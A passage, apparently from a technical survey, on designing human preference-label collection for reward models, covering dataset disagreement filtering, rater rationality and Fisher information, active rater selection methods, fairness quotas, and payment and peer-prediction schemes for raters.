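Single labels seem to be common in practice. *ResponseRank* (2025), which presents a method for learning how strong preferences are, kept one of MultiPref's four labels at random in its experiments "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". Several of the best-documented public datasets collect more than one label per item. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) had three people score each response and added two more if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. The table gives agreement as weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large differences more than small ones.

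| Dataset | Labels per comparison | Comparisons | Treatment of disagreement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5, average 3.41 | 10,681 | Keeps the three closest labels, drops wide splits | 0.47 at first, 0.79 in the final set |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 3 to 5 | 7,118 | The same, and drops near-ties | 0.49 raw, 0.88 filtered |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 3 to 5 | 40,476 | The same, but leaves near-ties out of training only | 0.89 filtered |
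| MultiPref | 4 | About 10,000 | Keeps every label | 0.27 raw |

The filtered figures are a poor measure of how much raters agreed. If five people choose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three will always give the same answer, so keeping the three closest labels produces perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on NVIDIA's six-step scale and with three or four raters, but the raw figures still measure agreement better.

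Filtering also discards a lot of paid work. The final HelpSteer2 dataset leaves out about half of the labels collected for it. For HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA dropped 10% of comparisons because even the three closest labels were too far apart, and another 22% because the average was close to zero.

Many of the disputed comparisons probably reflected differences in taste rather than mistakes by raters. Zhang and colleagues examined the individual labels and found that raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref's comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2's. They then studied samples of these disputes, many of which had several causes. In the MultiPref sample, the length or detail of the responses played a part in 38% of disputes, and errors in the responses played a part in 14%. In the HelpSteer2 sample, the figures were 44% and 24%. A collector who pays for repeat labels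 and then deletes the disputed comparisons therefore loses information about people's tastes.

NVIDIA's repeat labels may still have helped. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, while the same base model scored 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer, which had one rater per response. But HelpSteer2 also had different prompts, responses from stronger models and more checks on raters, so the repeat labels may account for only part of the improvement.

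The datasets also differ in how much they reveal about individual raters. MultiPref's 227 raters gave about 184 labels each. HelpSteer3-Preference had more than 6,400 raters, and its final labels average about 19 per rater, too few to judge most raters by agreement. For HelpSteer2, which had about 1,000 raters, Wang and colleagues note that the same people rarely judged the same items. Repeat labels in such a pool can identify disputed comparisons but not unreliable raters.

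### Which comparisons need a person at all

Before assigning comparisons to people, a collector can have an AI model judge some of them. Banerjee and colleagues spent equal sums on human data and on synthetic data, in which AI models wrote the conversations and chose the better responses. At budgets up to $1,000, synthetic data always did at least as well as human data, though its benefit levelled off after the first few hundred dollars. Human data costing $13,000 beat the best synthetic result on two of three models for helpfulness, but on none of them for summarisation.

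An AI model also judged the results, and its preferences may resemble those of the AI model that labelled the synthetic data. The judging model agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other, but they checked only 50 comparisons per task. The prompts and responses also differed, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if people and an AI model labelled the same comparisons.

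Banerjee and colleagues also tried mixing the two kinds of data within a $13,000 budget, and the mixtures did worse than the better source alone in nearly every case. They set the proportions by cost, without considering which comparisons people would be better at judging. *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), by Miranda and colleagues, addresses that question with a router that sends some comparisons to people and others to a language model. It chooses the division by predicting how well a reward model trained on the resulting labels would perform.

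*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combined a small amount of human work with large-scale automatic curation. Fewer than 20 trained people labelled comparisons over about nine months, at $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison. Their labels made up only a couple of percent of the final training data, but the team credits them with most of the improvement. Adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to the starting data had almost no effect, so wide coverage helps little if the labels are poor.

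Cost and accuracy are good reasons to use an AI judge when raters only apply the designers' rules or check facts. But they are not enough when raters decide a question on behalf of a population, because an AI's prediction of the raters' vote does not have the same authority as the vote.

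## Choosing which rater gets which comparison

After deciding which comparisons need a human rater, a collector has to choose a rater for each one. Choosing the person most likely to be right, as crowdsourcing research suggests, can fail for preferences. A reward model has to learn how much better one response is than another, and a rater who makes occasional mistakes can reveal more about that difference than one who makes almost none.

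### How much one label reveals

The standard Bradley–Terry model treats all raters alike. To let them differ, researchers multiply the reward gap, Δ = r(A) − r(B), by the rater's rationality, β:

P(rater prefers A) = σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

A rater with β = 0 picks at random, and β = 1 gives the ordinary model. If A's reward is higher by 2, a rater with β = 1 picks A 88% of the time and a rater with β = 3 picks it 99.8% of the time.

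To calculate the Fisher information that one label gives about Δ, take the rate at which the probability p of choosing A changes with Δ, square it, and divide by the variance of a single label. The rate is βp(1 − p) and the variance is p(1 − p), so:

information = [βp(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = β²σ(βΔ)(1 − σ(βΔ))

A higher β increases the leading β² but makes the rater's answers more predictable, which shrinks the rest of the formula. The table gives the information in one label from each of three raters.

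| Reward gap Δ | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 | Most informative β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.247 | 0.961 | 2.059 | 12 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.420 | 0.407 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.071 | 0.022 | 1.2 |

At a gap of 0.2, a label from the rater with β = 3 is about eight times as informative as one from the rater with β = 1. At a gap of 2, the label from the rater with β = 1 is nearly five times as informative. To see why, suppose each rater judges 100 comparisons with a gap of 2. The rater with β = 3 will probably pick the better response every time, and would do the same if the gap were 4. The rater with β = 1 will pick the worse response about 12 times at a gap of 2 but only about twice at a gap of 4, so the number of mistakes shows how big the gap is.

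Setting the formula's derivative to zero gives the most informative β, about 2.4/Δ. The most informative rater for a comparison is therefore one who would pick the better response 92% of the time.

Most preference comparisons are probably harder than that for raters. OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If they all wanted the same thing and every comparison was equally hard, each of them picked the better response about 84% of the time. Information rises with β until a rater picks the better response 92% of the time, so on a typical comparison a somewhat more rational rater would still have been more informative. More rational raters are less informative mainly on comparisons with a clear winner.

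A collector therefore has no reason to seek out error-prone raters, but can gain information by choosing which rater gets which comparison. For example, giving a close comparison to a rater with β = 3 and a clear one to a rater with β = 1 yields more information about both comparisons than the reverse assignment.

### When to ask the most accurate rater

Sometimes only the direction of a preference matters. To settle which of two medical doses is correct, for example, the collector doesn't need to know the size of the gap. At a gap of 2, nine raters with β = 1 would have to take a majority vote to be as reliable as a single rater with β = 3.

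It is also better to choose raters by accuracy when nobody knows their β. If a rater picks A over B 88% of the time, the gap between A and B could be 2 with β = 1, or 1 with β = 2, because the labels depend only on the product of β and the gap. The collector can use a rater's mistakes to estimate the gap only if other comparisons have already shown how often that rater makes them.

The result also depends on why raters make mistakes. Crowd-BT, the 2013 algorithm for ranking items from paired comparisons, uses a different model of error. Each rater has a probability q of reporting the preference that the Bradley–Terry model produces, and otherwise reports the opposite:

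P(rater prefers A) = qσ(Δ) + (1 − q)(1 − σ(Δ))

This is equivalent to the commitment model with η = 2q − 1. A rater with q = 0.9 produces the same labels as one who guesses on a fifth of comparisons. Such mistakes are as likely on an obvious comparison as on a close one, so they carry no information about the gap. A more accurate rater is therefore always more informative. At a gap of 2, a rater who guesses on a fifth of comparisons provides less than half as much information as a fully committed one.

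Crowd-BT chooses a pair of items and a rater together, selecting the combination whose label is expected to change its estimates the most. These include estimates of the rater's quality as well as the items' scores, so it sometimes selects a rater whose quality is uncertain in order to measure it. Apart from that, it favours accurate raters.

Real raters presumably make both kinds of mistake, and gold questions can help separate them. On a comparison with a gap of 6, a careful rater with β = 1 errs about once in 400 labels, while a rater who guesses on a fifth of comparisons errs about once in ten. The formula's useful mistakes are not the kind made by someone who misses obvious questions, so the collector should not keep such a rater for the sake of their mistakes.

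### Choosing a rater for the next question

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) presents a selection method based on the β model. The system keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions. It draws two items at random and calculates, for each rater, the expected error in its reward estimate after that rater answers, averaged over both possible answers and every reward function that is still plausible. It then asks the rater whose answer would leave the lowest expected error, updates the distribution by Bayes' rule and draws the next pair.

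Early on, when it is unclear which of two items is better, the system assigns the comparison to raters with a high β. Once it is fairly clear which item is better, the system switches to raters with a lower β to estimate how much better it is.

Barnett and colleagues tested this on simulated restaurant recommendations. Each restaurant had three features, such as cleanliness and spiciness, and 21 raters had β values spread evenly from 0 to 4. Over 100 questions, the method learned the reward more accurately than always asking the most rational rater, always asking the rater with β = 1, or asking a random one.

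The large rewards in this simulation favour the less rational raters. With the team's ranges for features and weights, the gap between two random restaurants has a standard deviation of about 30. Even a rater with β = 1 would make almost no mistakes on most pairs, so only the least rational raters' choices could reveal how big the gaps were. Gaps in real preference data are much smaller. The simulation also gave the system every rater's true β and assumed that all raters wanted the same thing. Barnett and colleagues list both issues for future work.

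### Adding the price of an answer

An expert's label costs more than a crowd worker's, and a system that chooses raters only by how informative their answers are will ignore the difference. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) gives each rater a price as well as a β. At every step, the system either acts on what it has learned so far or pays a rater to compare two items. It chooses by simulating many possible futures, so it can account for an answer's effect on later decisions as well as the next one.

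The main test simulated a system that recommends AI conferences to a student and had to learn from three professors which kinds of paper were most relevant. The professors charged nothing, but each question used up a day on which the system could have made a recommendation. Over 1,000 steps, the method earned more reward than alternatives that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. It also did much better when it could choose the professor than when it got one at random.

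The second result is less impressive because the professors' β values were 0, 0.01 and 50. The first professor guessed at random. In the paper's example, where relevance scores run from 1 to 8, the second would pick the most relevant kind of paper over the least relevant 52% of the time, and the third would essentially never be wrong. Choosing professors at random therefore wasted most of the questions. Freedman and colleagues note that the second professor can be more informative than the third about the size of a gap. That is true under the formula, but estimating a gap with a standard error of one point would take about 40,000 of the second professor's answers. The fixed-period alternatives also had to learn from this professor.

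When the team made questions more expensive, the system asked fewer of them, took longer to find the best conference and earned slightly less. A second simulation replaced human raters with COVID-19 tests, ranging from a $1.20 symptom survey to a $62 laboratory test. The method found the best simulated vaccine while paying for few tests.

A preference collector can apply the same idea without the planning software by dividing the information in a label by its price. If an expert has β = 2 and an ordinary rater has β = 1, the expert's label is worth up to 3.9 times the price of the ordinary rater's at a gap of 0.2. At a gap of 2, it is worth only two thirds as much as the ordinary rater's, so the collector should not pay extra for it unless they only need to know which option is better.

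Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate β. When several raters repeatedly judge the same pair, each rater's β is proportional to ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is the share of the time that rater picks the better item. A rater at 88% therefore has twice the β of one at 73%. In a simulation with two raters whose true values were 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, which means a typical error of about 0.25. The team calls this accurate, but the error is large next to a true value of 0.01. People also cannot judge the same pair hundreds of times independently, so anyone collecting real comparisons would have to estimate β from many different pairs.

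### Choosing the comparison and the rater together

Barnett and Freedman's methods choose comparisons at random. The method in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) chooses the comparison and the rater in one step. It also gives each rater a separate β for each topic, so a rater can be reliable on law but not on music.

The labels train only the final layer of the reward model. Call its weights θ and the difference between two responses' features z, so that the estimated gap is Δ = θᵀz. The algorithm works as follows:

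1. Collect labels on a small starting set and fit θ.
2. For every available comparison and every rater, calculate β²σ(βΔ)(1 − σ(βΔ)) × zᵀH⁻¹z, where H is a matrix that adds up the information from all labels so far.
3. Ask for the label with the highest score.
4. Refit θ, update H and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The first factor in the score is the information formula for a single label. The second factor, zᵀH⁻¹z, is large when earlier labels provide little information about the features on which the two responses differ. The label with the highest product shrinks the range of plausible values for θ the most. Statisticians call this criterion D-optimality. Because zᵀH⁻¹z is the same for every rater, the best rater for a comparison depends only on the estimated gap and each rater's β for the topic.

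Refitting after every label is slow, so the algorithm can instead take the 50 or 100 highest-scoring labels at once. In a simulation with 1,000 labels, batches of 50 cut the running time from about 1,000 seconds to 28. But scores do not change within a batch, so a batch can include several nearly identical comparisons.

Liu and colleagues prove that the most rational rater is not always the most informative, and suggest that questions about law should therefore go to people from other fields as well as to lawyers. But the theorem assumes that a non-lawyer sees the same reward as a lawyer, with more random error. If non-lawyers instead tend to prefer a confident answer that gets the law wrong, their mistakes all point the same way and will mislead the reward model. The theorem therefore doesn't justify asking non-lawyers about legal answers, though there may be other good reasons to do so,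 such as finding out whether they can understand the answers.

The simulations had 20 raters, five topics and 10,000 possible comparisons. With 1,000 labels chosen one at a time, the error in the estimated weights was 3.30 for random selection, 2.16 when the system chose only the raters, 1.48 when it chose only the comparisons and 1.25 when it chose both. Choosing comparisons helped more than choosing raters, and choosing both reduced the error by 16% compared with choosing only comparisons.

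The method also worked when the team gave it wrong values of β, but they tested only values that were too high and used them only in the selection step. Someone collecting comparisons will underestimate β about as often as they overestimate it.

### The test on PRISM

The 2026 version of the paper includes a test on PRISM. The team turned the dataset's scores into 42,306 comparisons and held back a fifth for testing. They grouped the raters into 14 clusters and the prompts into 22 topics. Each method could use up to 5,000 labels to train a reward model, which then picked one of the two to four responses to each prompt. The table shows the average score, out of 100, that people had given the responses each reward model picked.

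| What the system chose | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and raters | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Raters only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Comparisons only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Neither (random) | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Choosing both the rater and the comparison did best with batches of 50 and of 100, but beat random selection by a point or less. Choosing only the rater did better than random selection with batches of 50 and slightly worse with batches of 100. Choosing only the comparison, which had helped so much in the simulations, did worse than random selection with both batch sizes.

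Liu and colleagues report that choosing both beats every alternative by a statistically significant margin. The random method's results give some reason for caution, though. That method has nothing to update between batches, so batch size should make no difference to it, yet its average rose by 0.57 points from one column to the other. That is more than the 0.51 points by which choosing both beat it with batches of 100.

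The results on RewardBench are more encouraging. With batches of 50, choosing both the rater and the comparison identified the better response for 91% of the questions in an easy general set, compared with 79% for random selection. The gains on coding questions were mostly smaller.

A bigger concern is that the team estimated β for every cluster and topic from PRISM's own preference labels before the test began, then treated the estimates as known. The paper does not specify whether those labels came from the training data alone. With 14 clusters and 22 topics, and one topic's value fixed in each cluster, there were 294 values to estimate. A collector who estimated them within the 5,000-label budget would have about 17 labels per value, and would need those labels before selection could start. The training data held about 33,800 labels. If the team used them all, it estimated β from nearly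 seven times as many labels as the selection methods could use.

A company with years of records on the same raters may have that much information. For a new project, the PRISM result is an estimate of how much selecting raters could help if someone else had already measured them. Freedman and colleagues' simulations have the same problem, because their system also starts with the β values.

It is also unclear what happened when the algorithm assigned a comparison to a cluster other than the one that had judged it. People in PRISM scored responses to their own prompts, so the data usually contain no label from anyone else. The team could have restricted the algorithm to existing labels or drawn the missing ones from the fitted model. In the second case, the simulated raters would have behaved as the β model assumes, so the test could not show whether real raters do.

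The model needs only one fixed β to set the scale of the rewards. Fixing β at 1 for all 14 clusters on one topic also assumes that every cluster is equally rational on that topic. The test involved choosing between clusters, so it provides no direct evidence about choosing between individuals.

### Why β should not decide who represents the public

All of these methods assume that raters share one reward function and differ only in how accurately their comparisons reflect it. Careful raters with minority views will therefore get a low β, just as they get low agreement scores, and the algorithm may stop asking them. Its measure of progress will not show this loss because it counts only information about the shared reward.

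Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of raters' rationality could be tied to education, seniority or cultural background, and that a biased system might rarely consult some groups. They suggest auditing the estimates and putting fairness constraints on who gets asked. In a survey of the field, Liu and colleagues treat whose preferences to target as an open problem. The target could be an average of everyone's preferences, each subgroup's preferences or something more personal. A selection algorithm cannot settle this, so whoever collects the data has to decide which groups must be represented before ranking raters.

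### A rule that a collector could use

The evidence does not justify handing the whole assignment to an optimiser. It supports a simpler rule that uses estimated quality within fixed limits:

1. Sort comparisons by topic, and set the share of each topic's labels that must come from each population group.
2. Give every qualified rater a guaranteed minimum of randomly chosen comparisons, and calculate quality scores from these alone.
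3. Within each group, offer the remaining comparisons to the highest-scoring raters on that topic, with the close comparisons going to the best of them.
4. Stop assigning work to a rater who reaches a maximum share.

If raters are deciding a question on behalf of a population, the collector should skip the third step, remove people who fail attention checks, and choose at random from those left in each group.

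Suppose a collector needs 10,000 labels a month, 70% from one country and 30% from another, and has 30 raters in the first country and 10 in the second. Each rater is guaranteed 1% of the labels and can provide at most 5%. The guaranteed work takes up 4,000 labels, and the collector assigns the other 6,000 by rank. The ten highest-ranked raters in the first country and the five highest-ranked in the second could reach the maximum of 500 labels each. These 15 people would then provide 75% of the data.

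That pool is still concentrated, but much less than it would be without a maximum. A useful check is to square each rater's share of the labels, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total. The result is the number of equally busy raters whose personal quirks would average out to the same degree. Here it is 25, compared with 1.7 if the best rater in each country did all the work. The maximum should also apply within each topic, or one person could provide every medical label.

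The country quota and the maximum per rater have to be compatible. The second country needs at least six raters to supply 3,000 labels at a maximum of 500 each. If it had only four, the collector would have to recruit more people there or raise the maximum, because filling the gap with labels from the first country would defeat the purpose of the quota.

The guaranteed minimum protects good raters from an unlucky start. About 3% of raters who are right 80% of the time will get 12 or fewer of their first 20 gold questions right. If the system then stops sending them work, they can never raise their estimated quality. Random assignment also stops harder comparisons from lowering the best raters' scores, and it provides the overlap the collector needs to compare different groups' judgments.

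Li, Liu and Ji (2019), in *Combinatorial Sleeping Bandits with Fairness Constraints*, give an algorithm that guarantees minimum shares when people are not always available. Applied to raters, it tracks each person's shortfall, which grows by their minimum share every round and falls by one whenever they get a task. The system adds the shortfall to a weighted quality score and picks the available people with the highest totals. A rater with a 1% minimum who gets no work for 200 rounds builds up a shortfall of 2, which may be enough to put them ahead of a better rater.

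A larger weight on quality gives more work to the best raters but takes longer to meet the minimums. The guarantee covers the long-run average, so a rater could still get no work in a given week. The debt also grows while a rater is offline, and a collector may want to pause it so that raters don't return to a backlog. Li and colleagues assume that the system observes the value of each choice soon after making it. Nobody can observe the value of a preference label directly, so the quality score has to come from the random comparisons and gold questions.

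Those scores will be rough. A rater who is right on 80 of 100 checks has a standard error of 4 points, and two such raters have to differ by about 11 points before the difference is unlikely to be chance. With the checks spread over four topics, the figure for each topic is about 22 points. It makes sense to treat raters with similar scores as equal and to pull each topic score towards the person's overall score:

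adjusted score = (n × topic score + 20 × overall score) / (n + 20)

Here n is the number of checks on the topic, and 20 is a reasonable starting value that the collector can tune. A rater who got 9 of 10 medical checks right but averages 75% overall would have an adjusted medical score of 80%.

Matching by topic also has to allow for people who turn work down. Kang and Tay (2018), in *Task Recommendation in Crowdsourcing Based on Learning Preferences and Reliabilities*, estimate the chance that a worker accepts a task in each category and the chance that they then complete it correctly. The system recommends tasks from the category where the product of the two is highest. It uses gold tasks to learn the worker's reliability, but less often over time. With one natural setting, it needs about 100 gold tasks in the first 10,000.

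Kang and Tay's product of accuracy and acceptance rate is a poor guide when each task has only two possible answers, because a rater who guesses is still right half the time. Suppose a rater is right 90% of the time on medical comparisons but accepts only 40% of them, and is right 75% of the time on general ones and accepts 80%. The products are 0.36 and 0.60, which favours the general work. Replacing the accuracy p with (2p − 1)², which is zero for guessing, gives 0.26 and 0.20, which favours the medical work. The collector would then send this rater medical comparisons, but the rater would refuse 60% of them unless something made the harder work worth accepting.

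## Paying raters whose work is assigned to them

A rater who refuses most medical comparisons may be making a sensible choice, because that work can pay less per hour. Suppose every comparison pays $2, and a general one takes five minutes while a medical one takes ten. General work then pays $24 an hour and medical work pays $12. A system that sends the hardest comparisons to its best raters therefore lowers their hourly pay, unless it also pays more for them. Raters who notice this have a reason to refuse the hard work, rush it or keep their scores just low enough to avoid it.

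Paying by the hour removes the penalty but rewards slowness. The collector can instead time a few careful raters on each type of comparison and set the price for that type accordingly. In this example, the collector would have to pay at least $4 for a medical comparison.

### What changes when raters stop choosing

Workers know things about themselves that a system has to estimate, such as which subjects they understand and how fast they work. Under pull assignment, they act on this knowledge, and if they skip a task they lose only the time they spent reading it. Slivkins and Vaughan point out that a worker may turn down a well-paid task that doesn't suit them, because bad work would hurt their reputation and later offers.

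Push assignment loses this information unless raters can refuse work freely. If refusals count against them, a rater who doesn't understand a legal comparison is better off guessing, and the collector gets a random label instead of learning that the rater didn't understand. PLLuM's allowance for discarded prompts partly avoided this problem. A collector can go further by asking raters why they skipped each comparison and leaving skips out of the quality score.

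When a rater's score controls their access to work, it also affects their income. For example, if raters who score above 80% get 30 hours a week at $20 an hour and everyone else gets 10 hours, scoring above 80% is worth an extra $400 a week, far more than most bonuses. A flat price per comparison gives raters no reason to take care, since, as Slivkins and Vaughan note, they can make the minimum effort and lose nothing. Access to work may therefore be a platform's strongest incentive, even if nobody designed it as one.

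A test that only controls entry does less to keep raters careful once they start work. In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) credit David Evans of the online course company Udacity with pointing out that students who grade each other's work may do their best on the screening assignments that qualify them to grade, then take less care over the real ones. PLLuM's 100 expert-labelled items have the same limitation, although spot checks by senior reviewers gave raters some reason to stay careful.

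### Pay, removal and appeals in 2025 and 2026

Advertised pay varies widely. *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs compiles from platforms' public listings, compares roles open to US residents on 4 December 2026. For a typical kind of work, the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. In law, medicine and finance, rates ranged from $24 to $300 an hour. These advertised rates leave out unpaid time. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers, covers low wages, waiting for work, unpaid training, unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work. A union co-produced the report, so it is not a neutral survey, but an assignment system can easily make the problems it describes worse. Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) reports that Kenyan data workers have also organised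 over low pay, through the Data Labelers Association.

Like most of the workers in 凤凰网's feature, the Mercor worker Katya used a pseudonym because she feared retaliation. She had to pass a background check and install monitoring software. When she accepted the offer that came on a Sunday evening, she worked until she had to sleep. A quality score would attribute any late-night mistakes to her, even though the sudden offer and the lack of secure work contributed a lot to them.

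Raters are at particular risk of being removed for using chatbots. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026), contractors reportedly lost ChatGPT projects after using AI for evaluation tasks, and internal rules banned ChatGPT, Grammarly and AI detectors. The developer has good reason to object, because it pays far more for a human judgement than it would for a model's. But a flat price per comparison tempts raters to use a chatbot, and the ban on detectors stops honest contractors from checking whether an audit might flag their writing.

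Even good raters will sometimes fall below a strict cutoff. If a rule removes anyone who gets fewer than 16 of 20 gold questions right, a rater who is right 90% of the time will fail about 4% of tests. With monthly tests, that rater has a 41% chance of failing at least one in a year. Retesting raters who fail before removing them would cut the risk of removal to about 2% over the year, and allowing appeals would also catch gold questions whose answer key is wrong.

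Little is public about how appeals work, and raters may not be able to see the evidence against them. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*, summarises complaints against Scale AI over its Outlier platform. The allegations, which remain unproven, include extensive tracking of workers and failure to honour requests for their data. A rater who cannot get this data will find it hard to challenge a score.

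### Hidden effort and a noisy score

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues model how a payment rule affects a rater's commitment (η). The company announces the rule, and the rater accepts it if it beats their other options. A rater who accepts then chooses η. More care takes more effort, and each further improvement takes at least as much extra effort as the one before.

The company sees only the share of n checks the rater passed, not η itself. The rater passes each check with probability (1 + κη)/2. The signal strength κ is c̄ if an expert does the checking and 1 − δ if the rater judges the same comparisons twice.

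The simplest rule that rewards care is linear pay, a base plus a slope β times the share of checks passed. Suppose the rater's effort costs them kη²/2 in money terms. Raising η a little adds βκ/2 to expected pay and kη to the cost of effort, per unit of η. The rater stops where the two are equal, so the slope the company needs is:

β = 2kη / κ

Let k be $50 and the target η be 0.8. With self-consistency checks at κ = 0.8, the slope is $100, so each extra percentage point on the score earns $1. With expert checks at κ = 0.2, the slope must be $400. In both cases, a rater at the target expects to earn $32 more than one who guesses on everything, for effort that costs them $16. The company can lower the base so that the steeper slope doesn't raise average pay.

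But the steeper slope makes pay much less predictable. With 50 checks, chance alone gives the payment a standard deviation of about $5 when κ is 0.8 and $28 when κ is 0.2. At κ = 0.2, a rater who hits the target exactly still has about a one in six chance of earning at least $28 less than expected.

How much this matters depends on the rater's attitude to risk. A rater who cares only about average pay would accept any amount of luck, and one check would be enough if the slope were right. A risk-averse rater wants extra pay roughly in proportion to the variance of their pay, and that variance is about 26 times as large with the weaker signal. The company has to provide the extra pay or accept less careful work. Many raters are probably quite risk-averse about this income. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers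 and new graduates in a bad job market.

### A pass mark or a sliding scale

Many companies would find it simpler to pay everyone who passes a fixed bonus. Liu and colleagues compare this with linear pay by measuring each rule's shortfall, which is how much worse off the company is than if it could see η and pay for it directly. When raters are risk-averse, the shortfall is roughly proportional to the variance of their pay.

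Linear pay depends on an average of n checks. The variance of that average shrinks as 1/n, and so does the shortfall. Liu and colleagues prove that no payment rule can make the shortfall shrink faster.

With a pass mark, extra care improves a rater's chance of earning the bonus only if their score could fall on either side of the mark. More checks make the score more precise, which narrows the range of care levels where this is the case. A rater comfortably above that range gains almost nothing from further care and cuts back until the risk of missing the bonus outweighs the effort saved. The table shows what a rater who cares only about average pay would do in the model, with the same effort cost as before, κ = 0.8 and a $60 bonus for passing 82% of checks, the expected score at η = 0.8.

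| Number of checks | Commitment the rater chooses | Chance of missing the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 2.6% |
| 400 | 0.90 | 1.2% |
| 1,600 | 0.86 | 0.6% |

As the number of checks n increases, the rater moves down towards the pass mark but stays above it by a margin proportional to √(log n / n). The chance of losing the whole bonus shrinks only as 1/√(n log n), and the variance of pay shrinks with it. Going from 100 checks to 400 therefore cuts the shortfall to about 44% with a pass mark and to 25% with linear pay. These rates do not show which rule is better with few checks, because that depends on constants the theory does not specify.

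Pass marks do very well when people choose from a few distinct levels of effort. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work on this case by Frick and colleagues (2023), in which the shortfall of a pass mark shrinks exponentially. A pass mark is good for separating raters who guess on everything from those who read, but it is much less suited to encouraging a fairly careful rater to be a little more careful. It would make sense to remove only raters who score close to guessing and pay everyone else a sliding bonus.

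The support for linear pay comes from proofs and numerical calculations, not from experiments comparing it with pass/fail bonuses. Liu and colleagues' Prolific experiment on gold questions gave everyone the same kind of pass/fail bonus, so it cannot show which scheme works better.

The model also assumes that raters can raise their scores only by taking more care. Some shortcuts, such as always choosing the longer response, also pass a consistency check. Raters have more reason to use them when scores determine pay, so gold questions that catch these shortcuts become more important.

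Assignment by quality causes a further problem for a bonus based on agreement with an expert. Suppose the company sets the slope at $160, which is right for κ = 0.5 and a target of 0.8. It then sends its best raters closer comparisons, on which κ is only 0.2. At the same level of care, their expected score falls from 70% to 58%, which lowers their bonus by about $19. Extra care also adds less to their bonus, so their best choice of η drops from 0.8 to 0.32. The company can avoid this by basing bonuses only on the randomly assigned comparisons that every rater gets.

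### Paying for agreement with other raters

Both expert checks and repeated comparisons add work that produces no new data. If several raters already judge the same comparison, a company could pay them according to how well their answers match. Researchers call this peer prediction. The simplest version pays raters for every match, but then they can all earn the maximum by always giving the same answer.

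Dasgupta and Ghosh fix this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Suppose 80% of images are acceptable and two workers label all of them correctly. They agree every time, but two people saying "acceptable" at random 80% of the time would agree on 68% of images (0.8² + 0.2²), so each worker earns 0.32 per image. If both label everything acceptable, their expected chance agreement is 100% and they earn nothing. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning that no worker can gain by changing strategy alone, and that no other equilibrium pays more.

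Their proof assumes that each task has a true answer and that a person who makes no effort is right half the time by chance. But preference raters can use shortcuts that pay better than guessing, such as always choosing the longer response. If the order of the responses is random, two raters who do this will agree every time, although they would agree on left or right only 50% of the time by chance. They therefore earn 0.5 per comparison, while two careful raters who agree 75% of the time earn 0.25.

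In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed a payment specifically for comparisons. It requires three responses to the same prompt, X, Y and Z, and three raters who each judge a different pair. A rater who prefers X to Y gets a bonus if the rater comparing Y and Z prefers Z, and a penalty if the rater comparing X and Z prefers Z. An honest preference for X suggests that X is good and Y is weak, so Z is more likely to beat Y than to beat X.

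In the simplest case, every rater sees the same ranking without error, and all orders are equally likely beforehand. If X beats Y, then Z beats Y with probability 2/3 and beats X with probability 1/3. With a bonus and a penalty of 2 each, an honest answer therefore earns an average of 2 × (2/3 − 1/3), or about 0.67. The opposite answer loses 0.67 on average, and a guess averages zero. Adding a fixed amount to every payment can keep the total from being negative.

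The method needs no expert and no repeat labels on the same pair. It would suit a project like PLLuM, which had four responses per prompt, better than most preference datasets, which compare only two.

Real disagreement can reverse the incentive. Suppose a share s of the other raters have the same ranking as the first rater and the rest have the exact opposite. An honest answer earns 0.67 × (2s − 1) on average, so a rater in a 30% minority loses about 0.27 per comparison for careful, honest work, which is worse than guessing. A rater who knows they are in that minority can earn 0.27 by reporting the majority's preference. Chen, Feng and Yu acknowledge the problem, using the example of people who buy new phones early and people who wait. They say their assumption may also fail for political opinions.

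They tested the payment on stored rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people of the same sex, similar ages and similar regional backgrounds, chosen to limit disagreement. Over 75% would have earned a positive amount with their real rankings, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. Honest answers therefore usually beat guessing, but even in this selected group, up to a quarter of people would have earned nothing or lost money by being honest. The method also worked in further tests with less selective groups. Because nobody was being paid, the tests couldn't show whether people in a minority would learn to copy the majority.

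In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) return to paying for simple agreement. Their newer method pays a rater for each pair of responses that the rater and a randomly chosen peer put in the same order. If the other raters report honestly, honest reporting gives a rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of pay as any other report. Honesty is therefore also the best choice for raters who are risk-averse or who care only about reaching the minimum score for being rehired. This is an advantage on platforms where a rater's score determines their access to work.

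Rewarding plain agreement brings back the danger that all raters give the same fixed ranking. To prevent this, the team shuffles and rephrases the responses separately for each rater, so that raters have no shared order to coordinate on. Raters could still coordinate on response length. The guarantee also assumes a single underlying order, which raters see with different amounts of error.

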